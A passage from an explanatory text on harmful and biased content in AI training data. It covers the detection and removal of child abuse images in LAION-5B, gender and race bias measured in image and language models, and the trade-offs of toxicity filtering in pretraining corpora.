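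A small error in the specificity also changes the estimate a lot. If the specificity were 99.5% instead of 99%, the true rate would be 1.1%, about twice as high. If it were 98.5%, the true rate would be zero, and every flagged document would be a false alarm. Measuring specificity precisely enough to distinguish these cases takes a lot of labelled text. If a developer tests the classifier on 1,000 harmless documents and gets 10 false alarms, the real false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. The million documents could then include anywhere from no harmful ones to more than 11,000.

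The test documents also have to resemble the corpus. A classifier with a specificity of 99% on American news comments could have a much lower specificity on Glaswegian ones, and the formula's estimate of harmful text would then include harmless Scottish conversation.

A simpler check is to read a random sample of the flagged documents, as Elazar and colleagues did for phone numbers. If 34 out of 100 are harmful, roughly a third of all flagged documents are. But this doesn't measure how many harmful documents were left unflagged. In the example, a person would have to read about 1,750 unflagged documents to find one that the classifier missed.

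### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Searching the text of an image dataset covers only the captions and labels. Analyzing the pictures themselves requires other tools, such as the classifiers that researchers have used to label the people in LAION-400M by gender and race. When the tools are used to find child sexual abuse material, most researchers can't legally view the images to check the results.

LAION-5B, the source of much of Stable Diffusion's training data, has more than 5.8 billion image links with automatic ratings, including how likely each image is to be "unsafe". People had suspected for some time that the dataset included child sexual abuse material. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility in public chats as early as 2021. But nobody had measured how much of this material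 the dataset contained, partly because the law forbids most people to search for such images.

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the misuse of technology, found a way to search training data for child sexual abuse images without viewing any. He relied mainly on lists of fingerprints, or hashes, that child-protection organisations keep of known abuse images. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone resizes a picture, so Microsoft's PhotoDNA service uses a "perceptual" hash, which is meant to stay nearly the same when a picture changes only slightly. But when Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested PhotoDNA on photos of faces in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, it missed many altered copies and sometimes matched photos of different people.

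Thiel explained the procedure in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). PhotoDNA normally allowed five checks a second, so checking all of LAION-5B would have taken about 37 years. Thiel therefore started with the images that LAION's own ratings marked as most likely to be unsafe and sent their links to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked the images itself. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view such material, checked the matches and removed any false ones.

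Thiel then used the confirmed matches to find more. For each image, LAION had stored a list of numbers that roughly represents what the image shows, so he could pick out the images closest to the confirmed ones. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA. To find abuse images that were not on any list of known material, he used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, and sent its top results to the Canadian centre. Finally, he compared exact fingerprints in LAION's data with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

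Thiel found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links he checked were already dead, and some of the images they pointed to may have been online when developers downloaded them for training. His "gut feeling" was that the total could be two to five times what he had found.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. LAION (2023) said it had filtered the links before release. Thiel told Hendrix that the filter had relied partly on poorly chosen keywords such as "underaged", a legal concept that an image model does not recognise well. He said LAION could have removed every known image if it had worked with a child-safety organisation from the start.

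LAION later worked with such organisations and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Its partners supplied 16 million fingerprints of known images and links, and Thiel supplied about 3,000 more. LAION (2024) compared these with fingerprints of the LAION-5B images from early 2023 and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported.

If LAION had removed only the links to abuse images, anyone with the old list could have found them by comparing it with the cleaned one. LAION therefore also removed about 65 million other links that had high "unsafe" ratings and suspicious keywords, so that the 2,236 would be hard to find. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million links, including most pornography.

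LAION argues that 2,236 is an upper limit, since many of the links must be dead, and that claims of many thousands are therefore wrong. This is too strong, because the number is a limit only for images on the lists. LAION also matched exact fingerprints, so it would have missed resized copies of known images, as well as any image that no organisation had seen. Thiel's higher figure is a guess, as he says himself. The total is unknown, but it is at least a thousand.

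Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel estimated that thousands of models were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and his report recommended withdrawing those without safety measures. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that the company Runway eventually removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face. It is unclear how much the abuse images contributed to what these models can produce. The Stanford report acknowledges, in a passage quoted by 404 Media, that a model can also combine what it has learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography.

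Thiel could do this only because LAION had published its data. He suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees, but their developers keep the data secret, so outsiders can't run the same checks. It is somewhat unfair that the organisation that let people look got the bad headlines. LAION also complains that it first heard of the findings from a journalist, a day before publication, and so lost weeks in which it could have removed the links.

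### 80 Million Tiny Images

80 Million Tiny Images, another well-known image dataset, had a problem that anyone could have found with a simple text search. In 2006, researchers at MIT and New York University took more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and had a program download pictures for each noun from search engines. Researchers used the resulting dataset for years to train and test image-recognition systems.

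WordNet includes offensive words, and the program treated them like any others. In 2020, an audit by Abeba Birhane, then a PhD student in Dublin, drew attention to the labels, according to SFI's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020). VentureBeat reports that nearly 2,000 images were labeled with the N-word and others had labels such as "child molester". Searching the labels for a list of slurs would have found these at any point in the previous fourteen years, and would have taken a few minutes of computer time.

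The offensive labels would have been easy to delete, but the dataset also included photos taken up women's skirts without consent. Each image was only 32 by 32 pixels, which often makes it hard for a person to tell what it shows. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), the creators said there were too many images to inspect by hand, and that inspection might not catch everything. They took the dataset offline permanently and asked everyone to delete their copies. LAION could repair its dataset because child-protection organisations had spent years collecting fingerprints of abuse images, but no comparable list existed for upskirt photos.

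## Connecting bias in the data to bias in the model

An upskirt photo is harmful by itself, and a developer can deal with it by deleting it. A photo of a male engineer harms nobody. But if a dataset has thousands of them and very few photos of women engineers, a model trained on it may come to treat engineers as men. To find out whether a model got a bias from its data in this way, researchers usually follow four steps:

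1. Choose a group and a concept, such as women and engineering.
2. Measure how often the two occur together in the training data.
3. Measure how strongly the model associates them.
4. Do the same for many other concepts, and compare the two sets of numbers.

The second step used to be the hard one for images. A caption like "our engineer at work" doesn't mention gender, so a person or a program has to examine the picture.

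### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled nearly everyone visible in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. They worked from a copy downloaded in September 2022, when about 9% of the images were unavailable. A detection program drew a box around each person it found, 277 million in all. The team discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. That left 200 million boxes in 108 million images.

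There were too many people to label by hand, so the team used AI models in two stages. First, three models that can describe pictures each sorted a sample of three million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" (people of both genders in one box) and "unclear". The team picked 100,000 boxes on which all three models agreed, or two of the three in some of the rarer "mixed" cases. It then trained a classifier on these boxes and used it to label the whole dataset. The team produced the race labels in much the same way, with seven categories such as Black, East Asian and Middle Eastern.

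Two people checked 648 of the labelled images. They never labelled someone a man whom the classifier had labelled a woman, or the reverse. They sometimes chose "unclear" where the classifier had assigned a gender to a mostly hidden person based on clothing. On race, the classifier agreed with the two people about as well (Cohen's kappa 0.64) as they agreed with each other (0.65), where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The race labels are therefore about as good as a person's guess from a photo, which is not very good. They record how people look to others, which may differ from how those people would describe themselves.

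About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. White people appeared about four times as often as Black people, the next largest group, though more than half of the boxes had no clear race label.

Girrbach and colleagues then searched for captions containing any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of those images with its share overall. If a group makes up 2% of images overall and 6% of those with crime words, the change is +200%. The change was +57% for men, +51% for Black people, +206% for Middle Eastern people, and −22% for both White and East Asian people. The person in such an image may be a victim, a judge or an actor rather than a suspect, but a model still learns from the pairing of image and caption.

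### Comparing the labels with the models

To measure gender bias in the data, the team took all the captions that contained a given word and kept the images that showed only women or only men:

**share of women = images of women only / (images of women only + images of men only)**

If 600 of the images captioned "librarian" show only women, 200 show only men, and the rest show both or neither, the share of women is 600 / (600 + 200) = 75%.

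The first model they tested was CLIP, which matches pictures with text. CLIP turns every picture and every piece of text into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for a picture and its caption similar. The usual measure of that similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction. For each word, the team compared its similarity to a set of pictures of women and a set of pictures of men:

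**association score = (average similarity to women − average similarity to men) / standard deviation of all the similarities**

Suppose "librarian" has an average similarity of 0.26 to the women and 0.24 to the men, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its score is +1, which means CLIP places the word one standard deviation closer to the women than to the men. A word closer to the men gets a negative score. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all the words on the same scale.

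Each word now has two numbers, so it can be a point on a graph, with the share of women in the data along the bottom and the model's score up the side. The straight line that best fits these points gives a measure called R²:

**R² = 1 − (sum of squared vertical distances from the line / sum of squared vertical distances from the average)**

R² is 1 if the line predicts every score exactly, and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average score every time.

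For 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", R² was 0.71 when the test pictures came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other picture collections. The training data and the model were the same each time, so the result depends a good deal on which pictures the tester uses. The fit was also worse for a second list of words that included many adjectives, probably because adjectives often occur in captions that are not about people.

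The team also used two early versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures for each word, and took the share of women in them as the model's score. R² was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other. Both versions were trained on images from LAION-5B, so this comparison assumes that the two datasets have a similar mix of people.

The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions combined any particular concept with people who weren't white. This gap matters because the audit's most lopsided crime figure was for Middle Eastern people, and there is no comparable measurement of how much of that skew the models picked up.

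### Why a good fit is not proof of cause

R² measures how well one set of numbers predicts another, so an R² of 0.64 does not mean that 64% of the model's bias comes from its data. If an image generator drew women exactly half as often as they appear in its data for every occupation, 80% would become 40% and 40% would become 20%. The points would lie on a straight line and R² would be 1, even though the generator had added a large bias of its own.

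The other 36% doesn't have to come from the model either. Some of it could come from labelling mistakes, and some from indirect associations. For example, if "nurse" often appears with "caregiver", and "caregiver" with pictures of women, a model might link nurses to women even if the nurse pictures were balanced. Girrbach and colleagues left these links for future work. They did try fitting curves instead of straight lines, but this raised R² by only one to three percentage points.

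A correlation can also come from a shared cause. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) point out in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* that Stable Diffusion processes its prompts with a version of CLIP whose training data is private. If that data has the same stereotypes as LAION, which seems likely, some of Stable Diffusion's bias could come from CLIP's data, and the correlation with LAION would look just as strong.

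The direct test is to change the data and train again. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a way to do this for language models without repeating all of pretraining. They start from a saved checkpoint, edit the relevant documents in the data that came next in training, and rerun that part of the training. Then they compare the new checkpoint with the original one.

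One of their case studies used a test in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Models do better on it when the pronoun fits a gender stereotype, such as "she" for a nurse. The team swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned the professions in the test, and retrained. They conclude that existing ways of identifying the relevant documents, including co-occurrence, do not fully explain a model's biases. The method requires the training documents in their original order as well as the checkpoints, so outsiders can use it only on the few models released with both.

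### The amplification paradox

Since R² cannot show whether a model exaggerates a bias, researchers compare the percentages directly. Seshadri and colleagues did this for Stable Diffusion and 62 occupations, using four prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" and 500 pictures for each occupation and prompt. They measured how much further from an even split the model's pictures were than the training images:

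**amplification = |% women in outputs − 50| − |% women in data − 50|**

The average was 12.6 percentage points, which looks like a lot of amplification. This is puzzling because training is supposed to make a model match its data.

Most of the explanation turned out to be the captions. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the captions for pictures of female mechanics stated the person's gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The prompts never stated it. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of engineers:

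| Caption | Pictures | Showing women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the gender ("female engineer") | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Does not state it ("engineer") | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| All captions | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |

A model trained on these pictures draws women 8% of the time when the prompt just says "engineer", which is 42 points below an even split. The amplification is 42 − 25 = 17 points compared with all the captions, but only 42 − 40 = 2 points compared with the captions that resemble the prompt. The model has mostly learned the gender balance of the engineers whose captions don't mention gender.

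The number of pictures and the 8% are invented, but the other percentages are what Seshadri and colleagues found for engineers. Stable Diffusion actually drew women 10% of the time, so for engineers the amplification disappeared. The name "paradox" refers to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in a whole dataset shrinks or reverses when someone looks at its parts separately.

Across all the occupations, leaving out captions that stated a gender reduced the average amplification from 12.6 points to 8.7. Using only the captions worded most like the prompts reduced it further, to 4.4. This second step helps because a word can mean different things in captions and prompts. Some captions with "president" described the president of a business association or a basketball team, while the model usually drew a national leader when asked for a president.

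Finally, the team used the captions as prompts, and the amplification fell to 0.7 points. That number somewhat understates the amplification, because more than half of the captions specified the gender and the model only had to follow them. For captions that didn't specify it, the amplification was 2.1 points.

None of this helps a person who types "engineer" and gets nine men and one woman, but it does affect how a developer should respond. Adding a thousand photos captioned "female engineer" would raise the overall share of women in the data, but would probably do little for the plain prompt, because the model can already depict a female engineer. It would make more sense to remove the word "female" from some captions. Seshadri and colleagues similarly suggest rewriting captions to resemble what users type.

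### From Dolma to OLMo

With text, researchers can count gendered words instead of labelling pictures. In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues searched Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models, for 220 occupations. They sampled 100,000 documents for each and counted the male and female words in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 of the 220 occurred more often with female words. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85%.

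They then had the base model and two post-trained versions write more than three million short texts from prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...". The base model's percentages correlated strongly with Dolma's, whichever prompt the team used and however much randomness they allowed. The bias was also stronger in the base model's texts, where an occupation was on average 35 percentage points away from an even split, compared with 25 points in Dolma.

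Thaler and colleagues call this amplification, and they may be right, but they counted gender somewhat differently in the data and the outputs. They counted every gendered word near the occupation in Dolma, but for the outputs they counted whole texts and excluded any that mentioned both genders. A story about a nurse who argues with her male boss would have counted toward both genders in Dolma but been excluded from the outputs. That difference could explain some of the extra 10 points, much as the captions inflated the figures for Stable Diffusion.

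There is more evidence for the link with pretraining data from Yahia and colleagues, who looked at single test sentences instead of whole occupations. For each pair of sentences in two bias tests, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent, they measured which association was stronger in the corpus. Their measure was pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

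**PMI = log [ P(both words) / (P(first word) × P(second word)) ]**

Before training, a model showed no tendency to prefer the sentence with the stronger association in the corpus. The tendency was clear by step 2,000 and lasted for the rest of pretraining. In a small OLMo 2 model, bias rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also learning to predict ordinary text. Yahia and colleagues suggest that a model learns stereotypes the way it learns the rest of the language, from words that often appear together. If so, it would be hard to stop a model from learning the stereotypes in its corpus without changing the corpus.

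The post-trained OLMo models are harder to explain from their data. Occupations were on average 21 points away from an even split between women and men after SFT, and 25 points away in the final Instruct model, the same as in Dolma. But the Instruct model wrote about women more often than men in most occupations, while the reverse was true in Dolma. The score measures only the distance from an even split, so anyone who compared only the two numbers would wrongly conclude that the model matched its pretraining data.

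The SFT data was 61% male and 39% female, which is more balanced than Dolma. Thaler and colleagues think this may explain why the SFT model wrote about women more often. It doesn't easily explain why the Instruct model went past 50% women, but the preference data used in the next stage might. Both the preferred and the rejected answers contained more men than women, but the imbalance was larger in the rejected answers. Since DPO trains a model on the difference between the two, it could still push the model toward writing about women.

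### More women after each stage in Olmo 3

Gadhia and colleagues, who found the odds of a female character rising to 2.31, 2.77 and then 3.14 times the base model's as Olmo 3 went through SFT, DPO and RL, ran into the same difficulty. (The 95% confidence intervals run from 1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62.) Odds are the chance of a woman divided by the chance of a man, so the same increase in the odds can change the percentage a lot or hardly at all. Here is what it would do to three occupations with invented starting points:

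| Women in the base model's stories | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 40% | 61% | 65% | 68% |
| 90% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

This is how post-training can make women more common overall while carpenters remain male. Occupation had a far larger effect than the stage of training. With everything else equal, the odds that a secretary was a woman were more than a thousand times the odds for a carpenter.

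The stories had a higher share of women than the American workforce in all but the most male-dominated jobs, and each stage of training widened the gap. The base model already overrepresented women in nearly all of the 84 occupations the team first considered. By contrast, the first OLMo base model underrepresented women. The difference could come from the training data, but the prompts also differed. Gadhia and colleagues told the model to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity, and a model instructed to specify a gender may produce different results from one asked only to describe a typical day.

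The SFT data did not seem to explain the first increase, since its occupations were mostly male and its surplus of female words was only 7.7%. But the cause may still be in the SFT data, because both measurements had weaknesses. To find the gender of people in each occupation, the team ran a classifier on only the users' side of the sample conversations. SFT mainly trains a model to produce the responses, which could have included many female engineers. The count of female words was crude because it included "miss", which is also a verb. For the later increases, the preference data and the reward signal could also be causes.

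Counting women doesn't catch every difference, either, because a chatbot could write about equal numbers of men and women but make its stories about women less varied. In a second set of 9,600 stories, the prompt stated the person's gender. The base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than those about men. After SFT, the stories about men were the more varied ones, because their variety had increased a lot and that of the stories about women only a little.

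### Rebalancing the text

If a skewed corpus makes a skewed model, balancing the corpus should help. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues tested this in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), using 50 million tokens of web text, news and Wikipedia. The corpus contained about 592,000 male words and 235,000 female ones, so 72% of the gendered words were male. Their imbalance score, which measures the distance from an even split, was 0.216.

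The researchers first removed about 13,000 sentences with strong stereotypes. Then they changed male references to female ones in some of the remaining sentences, for example turning "He is a software developer" into "She is a software developer". They didn't make the reverse change because women were the minority. Removing toxic sentences can also change a model's biases.

They did this in two ways. The simple version swapped the words in half of the eligible sentences at random. The careful version skipped sentences about politics or history, where a swap could easily make a true statement false, and used a language model to choose most of the new words and check the results. A reviewer of 100 sentences judged that the simple version handled 40% of them correctly and the careful version 77%.

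The careful version reduced the imbalance score from 0.216 to 0.080 by changing 80,000 sentences. The simple version changed 190,000 sentences but reduced the score only to 0.121. Changing about 178,000 words from male to female would have made the counts of male and female words equal, so the simple version must have left the text with more female words than male ones. Like the score for OLMo, this score doesn't show which gender has more words.

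Neither version worked well for religion. The careful one changed only 6% of the relevant sentences, because people rarely mention a religion unless the sentence is about it. The simple one changed more, but the reviewer approved only 6% of its decisions.

To see whether balanced text makes a less biased model, Görge and colleagues fine-tuned three existing models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on it. They also fine-tuned the same models on the original text, a comparison that earlier studies had often left out. Most of the apparent improvement from the balanced text came from fine-tuning itself. On a test based on Reddit comments, where 0 means no bias, the largest model went from −4.75 before fine-tuning to −1.55 after training on the carefully balanced text, but training on the original, unbalanced text brought it closer to 0, at −1.16. The original text also did better than both balanced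 versions on two of the three other standard tests.

A simpler test did show an effect of the balancing. The models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a ..." for ten jobs that people stereotype as female and ten that they stereotype as male. The scores for the largest model convert to these percentages of female words:

| Training text | Jobs stereotyped as female | Jobs stereotyped as male |
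|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 71% | 21% |
| Original text | 60% | 20% |
| Text with gender-neutral words | 55% | 23% |
| Balanced with careful swaps | 74% | 47% |
| Balanced with simple swaps | 85% | 64% |

After the careful swaps, the stereotypically male jobs were close to even. The stereotypically female jobs became more female than they had been before fine-tuning, as expected, since the swaps added thousands of women and no men to the text. Still, the gap between the two kinds of job shrank from 50 percentage points to 27, compared with 40 after fine-tuning on the original text. Whether this counts as less bias depends on whether one cares more about the gap or about how far each kind of job is from 50%. Swapping in both directions, so that some of the nurses became men, might have improved both.

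The fine-tuning text was also tiny compared with the models' pretraining data. Görge and colleagues recommend balancing the data from pretraining onward where possible, and Yahia and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. But the effect of changing a pretraining corpus is hard to predict. In one of Yahia and colleagues' comparisons, a model trained on a mixture of Dolma and DCLM-Baseline, another filtered web corpus, preferred the stereotyped sentence 63.5% of the time, compared with 61.0% and 61.9% for models trained on only one of the two. Differences this small could be partly chance, and the mixture was not designed to reduce bias. A developer who designed a mixture for that purpose would still have to train a model on it to find out whether it worked.

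## Removing toxic text before training

Görge and colleagues could balance pronouns by swapping them, but developers usually try to delete toxic text before pretraining. "Toxic" roughly means profane, sexually explicit, insulting or threatening. In practice, a document counts as toxic if a filter flags it, and filters differ a lot. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers use simple filters that remove a small amount of text, such as pages from particular addresses or pages with explicit profanity.

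### Blocked sites and blocked words

The crudest filter compares each page's web address with a list and drops the matches without looking at the text. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes one list of 4.6 million addresses, aimed at spam and adult content, and another of 13 million unsafe domains. This method takes little computation, but it can make mistakes because it ignores what a page says. It removes a sensible page about contraception if the page is on a blocked adult site, and it keeps a death threat posted under a newspaper article because the newspaper's site isn't on the list.

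Word-list filters check the text of each page. For C4, Google removed every document that contained even one word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "sex", so the filter would probably have removed a leaflet about sexual health.

This filter reduced C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, removing less than 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, probably because a long document is more likely to contain a listed word.

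Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the documents removed by the list into 50 groups by their vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The list was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of race or ethnicity. When the researchers read a sample of removed documents, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were harmless, and several were about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

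The differences between dialects were larger. The filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. The dialect labels came from a program trained on tweets and American census data, so they describe a document's language, not its author. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4. Based on the removal rates, its share would have been about 0.11% without the word list. The list reduced the dialect's share, but Common Crawl and the other filters had already left very little of it.

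Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text. A list removes too much, including harmless text such as a cheerful match report that contains swearing, and it misses hatred expressed in polite words.

### Classifiers and thresholds

A toxicity classifier gives each passage a score, and the model's developer removes everything above a chosen threshold. Google's Jigsaw unit trained the best-known classifier, Perspective, on forum comments that people had labelled. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and its documentation suggests thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. In C4, a threshold of 0.9 removes about 5% of the text and 0.3 removes 39%.

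A classifier can keep a page about breast cancer that a word list might remove. But it also learns its annotators' mistakes, such as contractors in Ohio misreading Glaswegian dialect, and it can flag more harmless pages than toxic ones.

Some of the false alarms are about subject matter. A news report on a lynching describes hatred without expressing any. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, therefore trained a classifier called HarmFormer to sort pages into "safe", "topical" (about harm) and "toxic", for each of five kinds of harm. They used a language model to label three million web pages as training material. HarmFormer's F1 score was 85%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged pages that deserve it, with recall, which is another name for sensitivity:

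**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

Most of the false alarms were still pages that report on harm. The figure would probably be lower than 85% on the open web, because the team removed some of the safe pages, and with them some possible false alarms, before setting aside the test data.

### Which filters developers use

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and found eight approaches to filtering harmful text. Besides the filters above, these include choosing only reputable sources, selecting pages that resemble good text, and involving people directly. For BLOOM's corpus, communities of language researchers drew up a list of sites to include. Some reports, including those on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention filtering harmful text, and others gave it a sentence or two.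 Reporting has not changed much since then. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, mentions automated filtering of "not safe for work" content but does not specify the tools or thresholds an outsider would need to repeat it.

Stranisci and Hardmeier then tried seven filters on five samples from Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. They looked up the people named in the text in Wikidata, a public database, and measured how many mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans:

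| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
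| Resemblance to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word list and two of the classifiers removed text about Western women about two to four times as often as text about Western men. The filters were partly working as intended, since the most common occupation among the removed Western women was "pornographic actor", which was not among the five most common before filtering. Whether a corpus should exclude these women is debatable, but excluding them is different from excluding novelists and politicians.

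The choice of classifier matters as much as the decision to use one. Only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged were also flagged by profanity-check. Quality filters, the last two rows, turned out to be no substitute for either. The one based on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those that the other filters considered toxic, so a toxic sentence was more likely to survive than an ordinary one. Well-written text can be filthy. (Books are the obvious example.)

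### The 2026 audit

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters: C4's word list, the Hatebase list, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a classifier based on text from banned Reddit communities. It also tested three guardrails, which are models that screen what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. The text, again from Common Crawl, included about 73,000 sentences that at least one filter had flagged and 257,000 from the same documents that none had flagged.

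C4's word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. The guardrails showed the same pattern, but Dolma's classifier flagged these groups at nearly equal rates, and the Hatebase list flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones.

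The audit's percentages cover only sentences that some filter had already flagged, which is why they are so much higher than the 2% to 4% of mentions that the same word list removed in the earlier survey. A group with a higher rate in the audit could therefore lose less of its text. Suppose filters flag 50 of 1,000 sentences about one group and 200 of 1,000 about another. If the word list accounts for 80% of the first group's flags and 50% of the second's, it flags 4% of all sentences about the first group and 10% about the second. The audit's numbers also don't quite fit its description. If every sentence in the set set off at least one filter, the four filters' rates should add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to only 77%. The results point in the same direction as the C4 study, but they can't be used to estimate how much text about transgender people a filter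 would delete.

Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences by hand. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. These are not general error rates, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. They also reflect the judgment of only two people, who agreed with each other 85% of the time. Still, some mistakes were obvious. Dolma's classifier flagged a description of how to examine a wart, while an advertisement for sexual webcam shows passed all four filters.

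The guardrails labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 of the unflagged sentences as unsafe. For Meta's Llama Guard, more than two thirds of these sentences involved privacy or intellectual property, which none of the filters is meant to detect. The students often disagreed with the guardrails, so not all of the sentences labelled unsafe should be counted as harm that the filters missed.

### Rewriting instead of deleting

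A language model can also rewrite a toxic passage so that the corpus keeps the useful information in it. For example, it can change "Only a moron gives a toddler aspirin" to "Toddlers should not take aspirin".

Earlier rewriting systems needed models specially trained on toxic text. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) reports that a sufficiently capable general model can rewrite toxic text from instructions alone. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) combines the two approaches. A small model trained on toxic text helps identify toxic words, and the system makes the larger model less likely to choose them as it rewrites. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) also adds context that explains why a dangerous claim is dangerous. That project produced more than 100 billion tokens of rewritten text.

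Rewriting toxic text can lose or change its meaning, and the new text carries patterns typical of the model that wrote it. Rewriting can also remove the offensive language but keep the prejudice. "Those idiot women can't drive" might become "Women tend to be poor drivers", which would pass most toxicity filters.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) compared rewriting toxic text with deleting it. BabyLMs are small models trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. Training one took about 30 hours of processor time, compared with over 500 for BERT, an older and larger model of the same type. The training text includes children's books, subtitles and speech to children, but two classifiers still flagged 3.39% of its sentences as toxic or hateful.

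The team trained the same model on the original corpus and on three altered versions. They measured bias by averaging scores from two tests of whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences to alternatives, and they measured performance with tests of grammar and basic knowledge of the world.

| Change to the corpus | Bias | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the toxic sentences | Clearly lower | Slightly worse |
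| Deleted as many harmless sentences | Fell less than with toxic deletion | Slightly worse |
| Had Llama 3.3 rewrite the toxic sentences | Slightly lower | Slightly better |

The second row, the control, suggests that performance suffered because the corpus was smaller, while bias fell because of which sentences were removed. Trhlik and colleagues think that rewriting helped so little because Llama added its own style and biases to the text. Alternatively, Llama may have preserved the stereotypes because it was asked to preserve the text's meaning.

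Their conclusion that toxicity itself drives bias goes a little too far. Toxic sentences probably mention women, Muslims or gay people more often than random harmless sentences do. Deleting them may reduce bias partly because the model then trains on less text about those groups. A control that deleted harmless sentences about the same groups would have tested this. The model is also tiny, and they repeated runs to check for chance only in a different experiment, on swapping genders.

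### Whether to remove it at all

The strongest evidence for removal is that it works on the thing it is meant to change. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) describes 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, each pretrained from scratch on a different version of C4 or the Pile. For C4, the toxicity filters had these effects, as percentage changes from the model trained on everything:

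| Removed from C4 | Text left | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Pages with a listed word | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | – |
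| Scores below 0.06 | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

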